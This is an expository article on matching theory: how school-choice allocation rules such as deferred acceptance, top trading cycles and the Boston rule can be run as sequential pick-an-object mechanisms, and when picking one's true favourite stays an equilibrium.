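# Truthful play in object allocation when agents pick one option at a time

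## Allocating objects by full rankings, and what changes when choices come one at a time

Object allocation is the problem of dividing indivisible things among people without using money to decide who gets what. The standard example is seats in public schools; others are university places and dormitory rooms. Usually, every participant ranks the options, and a fixed procedure uses all the rankings to determine the assignment. Alternatively, each participant picks one option from a menu, and anyone who cannot keep her pick chooses again from a smaller menu. For several well-known procedures, the two methods produce the same assignment when participants are honest. It is less clear whether they give participants equally good reasons to be honest, and most of the theory on this question is fairly recent.

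*Pick-an-Object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2022) uses a model with a finite set of agents and a finite set of objects, including a null object that stands for going without. Each agent has strict preferences, meaning that she ranks all the objects, including the null object, from best to worst with no ties. An object is acceptable to her if she ranks it above the null object. She cares only about what she gets herself.

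An allocation gives each agent one object. An allocation rule is a function *f* that turns a profile of preferences, P = (P₁, …, Pₙ), into an allocation, and fᵢ(P) is the object that agent i receives. Capacity limits are built into the rule rather than specified separately in the model. For example, if a school has one free seat, the rule never assigns two pupils to it.

Many rules also use priorities, an ordering of the agents for each object. In *School Choice* (2003), which brought this theory to school assignment, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez stress that priorities are not preferences. State or local law typically gives priority to children who have a sibling at the school or live within walking distance, and a lottery breaks ties. Schools are objects for pupils to consume and have no preferences to misreport, so only the agents' truthfulness is in question.

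### Three rules on one example

Take three agents and three objects, one copy of each, all of them acceptable to everyone.

| Agent | Ranking, best first | Object | Priority order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | a, b, c | b | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | 3, 1, 2 |

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez take nearly the same example from a 1982 paper by Alvin Roth, and Che, Grenet and He (2025) use another similar one in *Allocating Students to Schools*. The versions differ only in the priorities for c, which don't matter.

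Serial dictatorship does not use these priorities. It puts the agents in a single order, often by lottery, and each in turn receives her favourite remaining object. In the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 takes b, agent 2 takes a, and agent 3 is left with c. The order affects the allocation. In the order 3, 1, 2, agent 3 would get a, agent 1 would still get b, and agent 2 would get c.

Deferred acceptance (DA), which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, uses the priorities. Every agent first applies to her favourite object. Each object goes provisionally to the applicant with the highest priority for it, and rejected applicants apply to the next object on their lists. The assignment becomes final after a round in which nobody is rejected.

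| Round | New applications | Provisional holders | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to b; 2 and 3 to a | 1 has b, 3 has a | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to b | 2 has b, 3 has a | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to a | 1 has a, 2 has b | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to b | 1 has a, 2 has b | 3 |
| 5 | 3 to c | 1 has a, 2 has b, 3 has c | nobody |

The result is 1-a, 2-b, 3-c. It looks odd, because agents 1 and 2 each hold the other's favourite. If they swapped, both would be better off and agent 3 would lose nothing, so the allocation is not Pareto efficient. (An allocation is Pareto efficient when no other one makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.)

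Top trading cycles (TTC) produces that swap. Each agent points to her favourite object, and each object points to the agent with the highest priority for it. Because there are finitely many agents and objects, at least one cycle must form. Every agent in a cycle receives the object she points to and leaves with it, and the procedure repeats with the agents and objects that remain. Here agent 1 points to b, and agents 2 and 3 point to a. Object a points to 1, b to 2 and c to 3. The only cycle runs from 1 to b to 2 to a and back to 1, so agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a. Agent 3 then points to c, the only object left, and takes it. The result, 1-b, 2-a, 3-c, happens to match the serial dictatorship in the order 1, 2, 3.

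After the swap, agent 2 has a, even though agent 3 wanted it and has higher priority for it. The literature calls this justified envy. DA never produces it, and gives every agent the best object she can get in any allocation that respects priorities in this sense and leaves no wanted seat empty. TTC is always efficient but may override priorities. The example shows that no rule can guarantee both efficiency and respect for priorities. Che and colleagues report that most school systems with centralised assignment have chosen DA.

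### When honest ranking is safe

A direct mechanism asks all agents for their full rankings at the same time and applies the rule to the answers. It knows only what people submit, so everything depends on whether they submit the truth. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent ever gains by a false ranking, whatever the others report. In symbols, write P₋ᵢ for the rankings of everyone except i, and x Rᵢ y for "agent i likes x at least as much as y". Then the condition is

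fᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) Rᵢ fᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every true ranking Pᵢ, every false one P′ᵢ and every P₋ᵢ.

Many natural rules fail this test. One is the procedure Boston used from 1999 to assign pupils, which resembles DA except that every acceptance is immediately final. In the three-agent example, agent 1 gets b in the first round and agent 3 gets a. Agent 2 is rejected for a, finds b already taken, and ends with c, even though she had the highest priority for b. She would have got b if she had falsely ranked it first.

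All three rules of the previous section are strategy-proof. Serial dictatorship is strategy-proof because an agent's report doesn't affect which objects remain when her turn comes, and the rule then gives her the one she ranks highest among them. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give a short argument for TTC. Suppose an agent who reports truthfully leaves in round k. Every object she prefers to the one she receives left in an earlier round, in a cycle without her, and she could not have broken those cycles by changing her report. The proof for DA is longer and goes back to Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981 and to Roth.

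Strategy-proofness can also be defined in terms of what each agent could obtain. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) calls the set of objects that agent i could get by varying her own report, with the other agents' reports fixed, her menu. It states the known result that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each agent her favourite object from her menu. Under DA in the example, agent 1 can get a by ranking it first and c by ranking c first, but no ranking gets her b, because agent 2 always applies for b and has higher priority there. Her menu is a, c and the null object. She receives a, the best of them, so she can't gain by lying. Under TTC her menu contains all three objects and she receives b. Agents never see their menus in a direct mechanism, but honesty is safe because each agent's menu depends only on the other agents' reports.

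Besides strategy-proofness, which concerns an agent's effect on her own assignment, two further properties concern her effect on other people. A rule is non-bossy if an agent who changes her report without changing her own assignment also leaves everyone else's unchanged. DA is not non-bossy, as the example shows. If agent 3 falsely ranks c first, she applies to c at once, and agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a without competition. Agent 3 gets c either way, but when she reports truthfully, her unsuccessful application to a sets off a chain of displacements that leaves the other two without their favourites. Under TTC, no report by agent 3 could affect the cycle between agents 1 and 2.

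Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez (2024) prove in *Local non-bossiness* that the bossiness of DA is limited. If a pupil changes her ranking but stays at the same school, her schoolmates stay the same, and only pupils at other schools can be reassigned.

A rule is group strategy-proof if no coalition can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. DA fails this test through the same misreport as before. When agent 3 puts c first, agent 1 moves up from a to b and agent 3 is no worse off, so agents 1 and 3 form such a coalition. Serial dictatorship and TTC are group strategy-proof. Szilvia Pápai showed in 2000 that, with strict preferences, a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is both strategy-proof and non-bossy, so DA's bossiness already rules out group strategy-proofness.

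One half of the proof is short. Group strategy-proofness includes strategy-proofness because a coalition may have a single member. Now suppose agent i can switch between two rankings, keep the same object, and change what agent j gets. Agent j is never indifferent between different objects, so she prefers one of the two outcomes. If i's true ranking leads to the outcome j likes less, i can submit the other ranking, which makes j better off and leaves i with the same object. This violates group strategy-proofness.

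To prove the converse, suppose a coalition has a successful joint lie. We give each member a new ranking that puts first the object she gets from the lie and second the object she gets from honesty. Starting from the honest reports, we switch the members to their new rankings one by one. By strategy-proofness, each member keeps her honest object, because if the new ranking got her the better one, she could have gained by lying alone. By non-bossiness, everyone else's object then stays the same too. If we start from the lying reports instead, each member already has the object her new ranking puts first, so she keeps it when she switches, and again nobody else's object changes. Both sequences end with the same reports but different allocations, which is impossible because a rule assigns only one allocation to each set of reports.

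This argument depends on strict preferences. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) shows that when agents are indifferent between identical houses, neither side of the equivalence implies the other. For example, a rule could be bossy because one agent's report decides how two identical houses are divided between two other agents, but no coalition could profit from that. The paper restores the equivalence with a version of non-bossiness that concerns only how well off the agents are.

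### What the revelation principle covers

The revelation principle lets the search for a rule under which honesty is safe be limited to direct mechanisms, instead of covering procedures with any number of rounds and any kind of message. Any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under some procedure is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the most general one to Roger Myerson.

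The proof starts with any procedure and an equilibrium of it, which gives each agent a strategy for every preference she might have. It then constructs a direct mechanism that takes the agents' reported preferences, plays the corresponding strategies for them, and carries out the result. If an agent lies, the mechanism plays the strategy meant for someone with different preferences. She could have played that strategy herself in the original procedure, and because the original strategies were an equilibrium, she would not have gained by it. If the original strategies were optimal whatever the others did, then so is honest reporting. A designer who wants agents to have such strategies therefore needs to consider only strategy-proof direct mechanisms.

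The principle is a claim about which outcomes are achievable, though people often read more into it. According to the Academy's survey, the honest equilibrium may not be the only one, and the others may be worse. The principle also doesn't establish whether actual people will find the honest strategy. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) observes that they often don't in strategy-proof mechanisms generally.

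The main limitation of the revelation principle here is that it takes us from an arbitrary procedure to a direct mechanism but doesn't guarantee the reverse. Breaking a strategy-proof rule's single report into a series of choices creates a new game, and its incentives need a separate analysis.

### From one report to a series of picks

A sequential revelation mechanism elicits preferences through a series of choices. The rounds of DA already resemble one. In the example, all three agents would start with the menu a, b, c. Agent 2 picks a, learns that she cannot keep it, and picks b from what remains. The other rounds in the table proceed the same way. TTC needs fewer picks, only four in this example. Agents 1, 2 and 3 pick b, a and a, which completes a cycle, and agent 3 then picks again. Agent 1 never has to reveal whether she prefers a to c. Straightforward play means always picking one's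 favourite object from the current menu. If all agents play this way, both procedures produce the same allocations as the corresponding direct mechanisms.

Letting applicants choose one option at a time is practical in national university admissions, where applicants in China and Brazil face thousands of programmes and could not rank them all. Bó and Hakimov add that applicants can gather information about their remaining options between rounds, and that they watch the allocation develop instead of receiving it from a computation they cannot see. This takes longer, however, and Mackenzie and Zhou (2022), in *Menu mechanisms*, warn of bottlenecks when many people must act one after another.

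In a direct mechanism everyone reports at once, so no report can respond to another. When choices come one at a time, a pick may reveal information that later picks can depend on. In the example, if agent 2 knows the priorities and is refused a after the first round, she can infer that agent 1 or agent 3 picked it. An agent's menu, meaning everything she could still obtain, may then depend on her own behaviour. Honesty was safe in the direct mechanism only because her menu was independent of what she reported.

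The difficulty comes from the number of strategies. Suppose one agent chooses between a and b after seeing another agent choose between them. She has four possible plans: always pick a, always pick b, copy the other agent, or pick the opposite. Only the first two correspond to a ranking, but the game allows all four. If she copies and has the stronger claim to the object, she punishes the other agent for picking honestly. Direct mechanisms rule out such plans because agents can submit only a ranking.

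Two notions of equilibrium deal with this differently. A dominant strategy is best against everything the others might do, including spiteful or senseless reactions, so an agent who has one need not think about the others. A perfect ex-post equilibrium is a weaker requirement. It is a set of strategies, one for each agent and each ranking she might have, such that nobody gains by departing from hers as long as the others keep to theirs. "Ex-post" means that this holds for every profile of preferences, so an agent would not change her strategy even if she learned exactly what the others wanted. "Perfect" means that it also holds after every possible history of play, including those that begin with somebody's mistake. So in a perfect ex-post equilibrium of straightforward play, agent 1 need not know whether agent 2 prefers a or b, but she does rely on agent 2 to pick the preferred one.

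In a direct mechanism, a report that is best against honest opponents, whatever their preferences, is also best against all reports, because any ranking the others submit is the honest ranking of some preferences they could have had. The two notions can differ when agents choose one option at a time. Mackenzie and Zhou remark that a dynamic procedure generally has many more strategies than the direct one, so honest play is generally no longer dominant.

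Even when truth-telling is an equilibrium of a sequential procedure, there may be others. Schummer and Velez (2021), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, found that when agents report in turn, even a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule can have equilibria in which some agent strictly prefers to lie. This happens only when agents are unsure of one another's preferences. The agent lies because she expects the truth to mislead the others about what somebody else wants. A similar problem appears in voting. *Vote Elicitation*, a study of procedures that question voters bit by bit, shows that the order of the questions can create new reasons to vote strategically even when the organiser reveals nothing unnecessary. These reasons disappear if the content of a voter's next question depends only on her own earlier answers, because she can then settle every reply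 in advance. Other voters' answers may still determine whether she is asked that question. The restriction can make the questioning less efficient.

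## Theory: which allocation rules can be run by picking from menus

DA and TTC are easy to run as a series of picks because both already work down each agent's ranking from the top. Some other rules cannot be run this way. Bó and Hakimov (*Management Science*, 2024) found the condition that separates the two groups. It concerns only whether picks can reveal enough about preferences to determine the assignment. For now, we assume that agents have reason to pick their true favourites, which is a separate question.

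### How the mechanism works

A pick-an-object (PAO) mechanism starts by giving every agent her own menu, a non-empty set of objects, from which she picks one. Based on all the menus and picks so far, the mechanism either stops and gives each agent the last object she picked, or rejects one or more picks and gives a new menu to each agent whose pick was rejected. The other agents keep their picks for now but may lose them in a later round.

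A new menu may contain only objects from the agent's previous menu, excluding the pick she has just lost. Menus therefore shrink from round to round, and an object left out of one menu never returns in a later one, even if the agent never picked it.

Designing a PAO mechanism means choosing a menu function S. This function takes a history h, the record of every menu and pick so far, and returns a menu Sᵢ(h) for each agent i. If agent i last picked x from a menu M, then Sᵢ(h) must be a subset of M that does not contain x. The subset may be empty, in which case she waits. The mechanism stops when every agent's menu is empty.

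Under these restrictions, an agent's first menu must contain every object she might end up with, since none can be added later. Her picks are also always consistent with some ranking, such as the one that lists them in the order she made them and puts all other objects below. If refused objects could return, she might pick a over b in one round and b over a in another, and no ranking would fit both choices.

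Bó and Hakimov say that a PAO mechanism *sequentializes* a rule f if, for every preference profile P, straightforward play by all agents leads to the allocation f(P).

### Where picking gets stuck

Not every allocation rule can be run by picking from menus, because in a PAO mechanism an agent loses the object she is holding each time she is asked to choose again. Without this restriction, we could learn everybody's full ranking by offering enough menus, and could then run any rule.

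Bó and Hakimov show this with an artificial rule for one agent and three objects. If she ranks them o₁, o₂, o₃, she receives o₁. If she ranks them o₁, o₃, o₂, she receives o₃. With any other ranking, she receives nothing.

Her first menu has to contain o₁, o₃ and the null object, because she might end up with any of them. Suppose she picks o₁. Both rankings above are still possible, and the right assignment depends on whether she prefers o₂ or o₃. Finding out requires another menu, which can't include o₁. If she then picks o₂, she should have been assigned o₁, which is no longer available. If the mechanism stops and lets her keep o₁, the assignment is wrong whenever her ranking is o₁, o₃, o₂. Leaving o₂ off the first menu doesn't help either, because then she never compares it with o₃. Bó and Hakimov call this situation an informational gridlock.

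This rule isn't strategy-proof, because an agent with the ranking o₁, o₃, o₂ gets o₃ but could get o₁ by swapping the last two objects in her report. Any strategy-proof rule for a single agent can be run by picking from menus. Such a rule always gives her the favourite from a fixed set of objects, so the mechanism can offer her that set, let her pick once and stop. With two agents, strategy-proofness no longer guarantees that a rule can be run by picking from menus.

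### Monotonic discoverability

The condition that rules out gridlock depends on what the picks have revealed so far. Let μ be the allocation that gives each agent her current pick. The rule need not be able to choose μ. In the first round of the three-agent example, for instance, agents 2 and 3 both pick a, which has only one copy.

Let L(P, μ) be the set of all profiles P′ in which every agent i ranks the same objects above the current pick μ(i) as in P, and in the same order. The rankings below μ(i) may differ from those in P in any way. After the first picks in the example, L(P, μ) contains every profile in which agent 1 ranks b first and agents 2 and 3 rank a first.

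A rule f satisfies *monotonic discoverability* if, for every profile P and every allocation μ, either

f(P) = μ,

or there is an agent i such that

fᵢ(P′) ≠ μ(i) for every P′ in L(P, μ).

In words, whenever the current picks are not the final assignment, at least one agent has picked an object they will not receive, however the agents rank the objects they haven't reached yet. The mechanism can therefore reject that pick and never have to reverse the rejection.

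The definition implies that if a discoverable rule selects μ at one profile in L(P, μ), it selects μ at every profile in that set. If it selected a different allocation at another profile there, some agent's pick under μ would have to be wrong throughout the set, including at the profile where the rule selects μ. So the allocation never depends on how agents order the objects below the ones they receive. The one-agent rule above is therefore not discoverable, because swapping o₂ and o₃ below o₁ changes the outcome.

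### Why the condition is necessary and sufficient

An individually rational rule never gives an agent an object she finds unacceptable. Bó and Hakimov prove (Theorem 1) that some PAO mechanism sequentializes such a rule f if and only if f satisfies monotonic discoverability.

To show that the condition is sufficient, we can give every agent a first menu of all the objects, including the null object, and afterwards remove only the picks she has lost. Under straightforward play, each agent then goes down her ranking without skipping anything, so the history shows exactly which objects she ranks above her current pick, and in what order. The profiles that fit the history are those in L(P, μ), where P is the true profile and μ the current picks.

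If f chooses μ at every profile in this set, the mechanism can stop. Otherwise, some agent's current pick is an object that f does not assign her at any profile in the set, so the mechanism rejects it and she picks again. The true profile P is always in the set, so the mechanism never rejects an object that f assigns to an agent at P. Each agent can have only finitely many objects rejected, so the process must end, and it can end only at f(P).

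The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that f violates the condition and that some PAO mechanism sequentializes it. Then there are a profile P and an allocation μ such that f(P) is not μ, but each agent i receives μ(i) at some profile in L(P, μ), possibly a different one for each agent.

Let the agents play according to P. As long as an agent's menu contains μ(i) or something she prefers to it, she makes the same pick at every profile in L(P, μ), because those profiles agree on everything down to μ(i). Suppose an agent i is the first to get a menu on which she ranks everything below μ(i). Up to then the history is the same at every profile in the set, so she gets this menu at all of them. At one of them, f gives her μ(i). But μ(i) is not on the menu and can't come back, so the mechanism would produce the wrong allocation there.

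Hence no agent ever gets such a menu. Play is then the same at every profile in L(P, μ), and so is the final allocation. Each agent i receives μ(i) at at least one of these profiles, so the common allocation must be μ. This contradicts the assumption that f(P) is not μ. The problem is the one-agent gridlock on a larger scale. The picks are wrong together, but each could still be right for the agent who holds it, so the mechanism can neither stop nor refuse anyone.

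Neither half of this argument uses individual rationality. Bó and Hakimov need it because their proof uses shorter menus, which leave out objects an agent can no longer get. They also give a practical reason for the restriction. Under a rule that is not individually rational, an agent might find everything on a menu unacceptable and still have to choose carefully, because her pick could affect the outcome.

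### The canonical menus

The theorem says when a suitable mechanism exists, and there are usually several. Bó and Hakimov single out a canonical one. For a history h, let F(h) be the set of all allocations that f chooses at profiles consistent with the picks in h, and let Fᵢ(h) be the set of objects that agent i receives in at least one of those allocations. At the start, each agent's menu is everything the rule could ever assign to her. After that,

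Sᵢ(h) = Fᵢ(h), if F(h) contains more than one allocation and agent i's last pick is not in Fᵢ(h);

Sᵢ(h) is empty otherwise.

An agent picks again only when she can no longer get her current pick, and her new menu lists exactly what she can still get. Under an individually rational rule, every menu includes the null object. An agent who picks it is finished, because she has turned down everything else on her menu.

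In the three-agent example of the canonical mechanism for DA, agent 1 ranks the objects b, a, c, and agents 2 and 3 rank them a, b, c. The priority orders are 1, 3, 2 at a; 2, 1, 3 at b; and 3, 1, 2 at c.

| Round | Menus | Picks | Pick that is now impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone: a, b, c, null | 1 picks b; 2 and 3 pick a | Agent 2's |
| 2 | Agent 2: b, c, null | 2 picks b | Agent 1's |
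| 3 | Agent 1: a, c, null | 1 picks a | Agent 3's |
| 4 | Agent 3: c, null | 3 picks c | None |

After round 1, agent 2 can no longer get a. Agent 3 has higher priority there, and the only agent who could displace agent 3 is agent 1, who also has higher priority than agent 2. Agent 1 could still lose b, since agent 2 would displace her by picking it. But agent 2 might pick c instead, so the mechanism can't reject agent 1 before round 2. Similarly, agent 3 keeps a until agent 1 picks it.

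Agent 3's second menu does not include b, although she has never picked it. Agent 2 holds b by then and has the highest priority for it, so agent 3 can never get it. If menus dropped only past picks, as in the sufficiency proof, agent 3 would be offered b, c and the null object, pick b, be rejected, and pick c in a fifth round. The allocation would be the same, because an application that is certain to be rejected displaces nobody. The canonical version takes six picks, and the version with the larger menus takes seven.

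For DA, the canonical menu is easy to compute. After an agent is refused, her new menu contains exactly the objects she would provisionally hold if she applied now. She keeps such an object if everyone who moves after her picks the null object. She can never get any other object later, because under DA only agents with higher priority can replace an object's current holders. For this rule, the canonical mechanism is the same as the iterative deferred acceptance mechanism that Bó and Hakimov studied earlier, in the version where students apply to one college at a time.

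TTC starts from the same menus and picks. Agents 1 and 2 trade immediately, regardless of how anyone ranks the remaining objects, so agent 3's second menu contains only c and the null object. The next table shows how refusals and menus differ across rules after the same first round.

| Rule | Who loses her first pick | Her second menu | Final allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Agent 2 | b, c, null | 1-a, 2-b, 3-c |
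| Boston | Agent 2 | c, null | 1-b, 2-c, 3-a |
| TTC | Agent 3 | c, null | 1-b, 2-a, 3-c |
| Serial dictatorship (order 1, 2, 3) | Agent 3 | c, null | 1-b, 2-a, 3-c |

DA and the Boston rule both reject agent 2, but only DA still offers her b, because the Boston rule has already assigned b to agent 1 permanently.

Serial dictatorship is slightly awkward to run as a PAO mechanism. Usually each agent chooses once, when her turn comes. In a PAO mechanism, everyone picks in the first round, and agents late in the order may have to pick again each time someone ahead of them takes what they wanted. If n agents all rank n objects the same way, the agent in position k picks k times, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 picks instead of n. Bó and Hakimov accept that for this rule the canonical version may be harder to understand than the alternatives.

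### Generalized deferred acceptance

Monotonic discoverability is tedious to check directly because it involves every profile and every allocation, so Bó and Hakimov describe a large family of procedures that always satisfy it. In a *generalized deferred acceptance procedure*, whether a college keeps an applicant may depend on what is happening at every college, whereas in ordinary DA it depends only on who else has applied to that college.

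An update function Ψ defines the procedure. From the current provisional assignment μ and the new proposals μ′, it produces a new provisional assignment Ψ(μ, μ′), in which each agent has the object she already held, the object she just proposed to, or nothing. At first, nobody holds anything and everyone proposes to her favourite object. In each later step, each agent who has just been left with nothing proposes to her favourite among the objects that have not yet rejected her. The procedure ends when a step produces no rejections.

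Different choices of Ψ give the familiar rules:

- For DA, each object keeps the agents with the highest priority among its current holders and its new applicants, up to its capacity.
- For the Boston rule, which *Multi-District School Choice* (2024) also calls immediate acceptance, current holders are safe, and new applicants compete only for the seats that are left.
- For TTC, a proposal amounts to pointing at an object. An agent keeps pointing until the object leaves in a cycle without her, and that counts as a rejection. Several agents may point to the same object in the meantime, which the definition allows.

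Bó and Hakimov add that the trading cycles rules of Pycia and Ünver, a broad class that contains TTC, can also be written in this form.

The proof that all such rules are discoverable uses Theorem 1 instead of checking the definition directly. It constructs a PAO mechanism in which each agent's first menu is full, later menus remove only past picks, and Ψ determines whom to refuse. Under straightforward play, this mechanism copies the procedure step by step, so it sequentializes the rule. By the necessity half of Theorem 1, the rule must then satisfy monotonic discoverability.

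We can infer little about incentives from the condition. The Boston rule is on the list, and the PAO mechanism runs it exactly, but agent 2 still has the same reason to claim b first.

Root and Ahn (2023), in *Local Priority Mechanisms*, study a similar family that excludes Boston. Their algorithm also starts by giving all agents their favourites. If that allocation isn't feasible, certain agents, called local compromisers, move to their next choices, and the algorithm repeats this until it reaches a feasible allocation. Who has to compromise depends only on the current infeasible allocation, not on preferences or on how the algorithm got there. Any rule of this kind can also run as a PAO mechanism, since the compromisers never get back what they give up.

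DA for schools, TTC for houses and serial dictatorship all belong to this family. In the example, DA follows the same sequence as before. Agent 2 compromises when she and agent 3 both have a, agent 1 compromises when she and agent 2 both have b, and so on.

The example also shows why the Boston rule doesn't fit. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both have b and agent 3 has a. If agent 2 picked b after losing a, she must move on under the Boston rule, because agent 1 already held b. But if agent 2 had ranked b first, all three would have made these picks in the first round, and agent 1 would have to move on, because agent 2 has higher priority. So the same infeasible allocation requires a different compromiser in each case. A generalized DA procedure can handle both cases, because Ψ distinguishes agents who already held an object from those who have just applied for it.

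Root and Ahn's approach is appealing partly because it works for unusual constraints. In their example, a house can go either to one agent or to all the agents together. They see no obvious way to adapt TTC to that problem, but their construction immediately produces candidate rules.

### A rule that needs a longer memory

Generalized DA does not cover every discoverable rule, because Ψ uses only limited information about earlier picks. Bó and Hakimov show this with another one-agent rule. The agent receives o₁ if it is her favourite, o₂ if her ranking is o₃, o₁, o₂, and nothing otherwise.

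A PAO mechanism for this rule offers the agent o₁, o₂, o₃ and the null object. If she picks o₁, she keeps it. If she picks o₃, the mechanism refuses it, because the rule never assigns it. If she then picks o₁, the mechanism refuses that too, because it isn't her favourite, and offers o₂ and the null object. If she now picks o₂, her ranking must be o₃, o₁, o₂, and she keeps it. An agent who picks o₂ earlier is refused it and ends up with nothing.

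No update function can do this. She holds nothing when she proposes to o₁, whether this is her first proposal or she has just lost o₃. The inputs to Ψ are the same in both cases, but the rule requires acceptance in the first and rejection in the second. A PAO mechanism can treat the two cases differently because its menus may depend on the whole history.

This rule is also artificial, and it isn't strategy-proof, since an agent with the ranking o₃, o₁, o₂ would do better to pick o₁ at once. It is meant only to separate the definitions, but it also exposes a problem with the canonical formula. The rule never assigns o₃, so the formula leaves it off the first menu, and an agent with the ranking o₃, o₁, o₂ picks o₁. This history is consistent with o₁ being her favourite, so o₁ counts as a possible assignment, and the mechanism stops and gives it to her, even though the rule assigns her o₂.

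So the printed formula does not sequentialize every discoverable rule, although Bó and Hakimov use it to prove that half of Theorem 1. Their proof assumes that the history reveals everything an agent ranks above her current pick, which is true only if the menus have not hidden anything relevant from her. The theorem still holds, because menus that drop only past picks can sequentialize every discoverable rule. The shorter menus are harmless for DA, where the omitted objects would reject the agent without affecting the others. For an unfamiliar rule, a designer would have to check that omitting objects an agent can't get doesn't also omit information needed to determine the allocation.

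### A strategy-proof rule that gets stuck

A rule can fail to be discoverable even if agents can't manipulate it, although the rules that have failed so far were manipulable. Bó and Hakimov give an example with two agents and four objects, and we can assume that both agents find all four acceptable. Agent 1 receives her favourite. Agent 2 receives whichever she prefers of the two objects that agent 1 likes least.

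This rule is strategy-proof. Agent 1 always gets her first choice, so she cannot gain by misreporting. Agent 2 gets the better of two objects, and her report does not affect which two they are.

Now suppose agent 1 picks o₁ and agent 2 picks o₃. Agent 1's pick is right, but agent 2's is right only if o₃ is among agent 1's bottom two. If agent 1's ranking is o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄, agent 2 should keep o₃, but if it is o₁, o₃, o₂, o₄, agent 2 should have to choose between o₂ and o₄. The mechanism can't stop, because agent 1's pick doesn't show which ranking she has. It also has no reason to refuse agent 2's pick, which may be correct. Agent 1 would reveal more of her ranking only if the mechanism took away o₁, the object she is supposed to receive.

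The rule is bossy, because agent 1 can change what agent 2 gets by rearranging the bottom of her ranking, without changing her own assignment. But DA is also bossy and still discoverable, so bossiness alone isn't the obstacle. In the earlier example, agent 3 changed the others' assignments by ranking c first and skipping a, an object she ranks above the one she receives. Under DA, all such influence comes from applications that agents make on their way down to their final assignment, and a PAO mechanism observes exactly those choices. In the rule with four objects, agent 1's influence comes from how she ranks objects she never needs to pick.

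Strategy-proofness and monotonic discoverability are therefore independent. Boston has the second property without the first, and this rule has the first without the second.

### What the last pick is worth

All these difficulties disappear if agents don't have to receive their last pick. Agents can then keep picking until their choices reveal their full rankings, and the mechanism computes the allocation at the end. Mackenzie and Zhou note that every rule has a menu mechanism that imitates the direct mechanism in this way.

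The drawback is that agents can no longer tell much from their picks about what they will receive. Under the one-agent rule that led to gridlock, an agent with the ranking o₁, o₂, o₃ would pick o₁, then pick o₂ from a menu without o₁, and perhaps go on to further menus, only to receive o₁ after all. She couldn't infer from a new menu that she had lost her previous pick, and she wouldn't know at any stage what she was holding. Bó and Hakimov object to such procedures because an agent may end up with something she picked long before, and the connection between her choices and her assignment is unclear.

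In a PAO mechanism, a pick works like a request. The agent keeps the object she picks unless the others' picks make that impossible under the allocation rule. If she loses it, the organiser can tell her why. In the DA example, the organiser could tell agent 2 that someone with higher priority for a has also picked it. This is the actual reason for the refusal, so the organiser already has the information.

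Another drawback of the four-object rule is that agent 1 would have to keep picking after her own assignment was settled, just to determine which objects agent 2 may choose from. She would have nothing at stake in those picks, so she would have no particular reason to make them carefully.

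## Theory: when picking one's favourite is an equilibrium

Monotonic discoverability ensures that honest picks lead to the right allocation, but it doesn't give agents a reason to pick honestly. Bó and Hakimov's Theorem 2 shows that an individually rational rule can be run by a PAO mechanism with straightforward play as a perfect ex-post equilibrium if and only if the rule is strategy-proof as well as monotonically discoverable. Straightforward play is then an equilibrium in every PAO mechanism that sequentializes the rule, so a designer can choose longer or shorter menus without removing the incentive to pick honestly.

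To write the equilibrium condition in symbols, let sⱼ be straightforward play according to agent j's true ranking, and let Oᵢ(h; s) be the object agent i ends up with if play continues from history h under the strategies s. Then

Oᵢ(h; sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) Rᵢ Oᵢ(h; s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every history h, every other strategy s′ᵢ and every preference profile.

### A deviation amounts to a false report

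The first case is an agent who deviates from the start while everyone else picks honestly. Her later picks may depend on the menus she sees, but in any single run she makes a finite list of picks. In a PAO mechanism, some ranking always fits that list, so an agent who had that ranking and picked honestly would have produced the same run.

The mechanism sequentializes f, so this run ends in the allocation that f selects for the made-up ranking and the others' true rankings. The deviating agent therefore gets what she would have got by submitting the made-up ranking to the direct mechanism. Since f is strategy-proof, she can't prefer that to what she would get by submitting her true ranking.

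In the three-agent example under DA, agent 1 ranks the objects b, a, c and ends up with a. Suppose she picks a first, hoping to come back for b later. She has the highest priority for a, so she keeps it and never gets another menu. She would get the same result by submitting the ranking a, b, c.

### Histories with past mistakes

A perfect ex-post equilibrium also requires honesty to be optimal after somebody has already picked dishonestly. Suppose agent i has so far picked ω₁, …, ωₖ, for whatever reason. If she is honest from now on, her whole run will fit the ranking

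Tᵢ = ω₁, …, ωₖ, followed by all other objects in her true order.

If she does something else, her run will fit a ranking Dᵢ that starts with the same k objects and orders the others differently.

The other agents may have made mistakes too, but they are honest from now on. So each other agent j's run fits a ranking Tⱼ that is built in the same way and doesn't depend on what agent i does next. Agent i therefore ends up with x = fᵢ(Tᵢ, T₋ᵢ) if she is honest and y = fᵢ(Dᵢ, T₋ᵢ) if she isn't.

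Neither Tᵢ nor Dᵢ need be her true ranking, so we apply strategy-proofness twice to find which of these she prefers. An agent with the true ranking Tᵢ would not gain by reporting Dᵢ, so x is at least as high as y in Tᵢ. An agent with the true ranking Dᵢ would not gain by reporting Tᵢ, so y is at least as high as x in Dᵢ. If x or y is one of the past picks, then both are, and because the two rankings agree on those, x and y must be the same object. Otherwise both are among the remaining objects, which Tᵢ lists in her true order, so she likes x at least as much as y. Bó and Hakimov call this property recursive dominance and derive it from a 2016 result by Guillaume Haeringer and Hanna Hałaburda.

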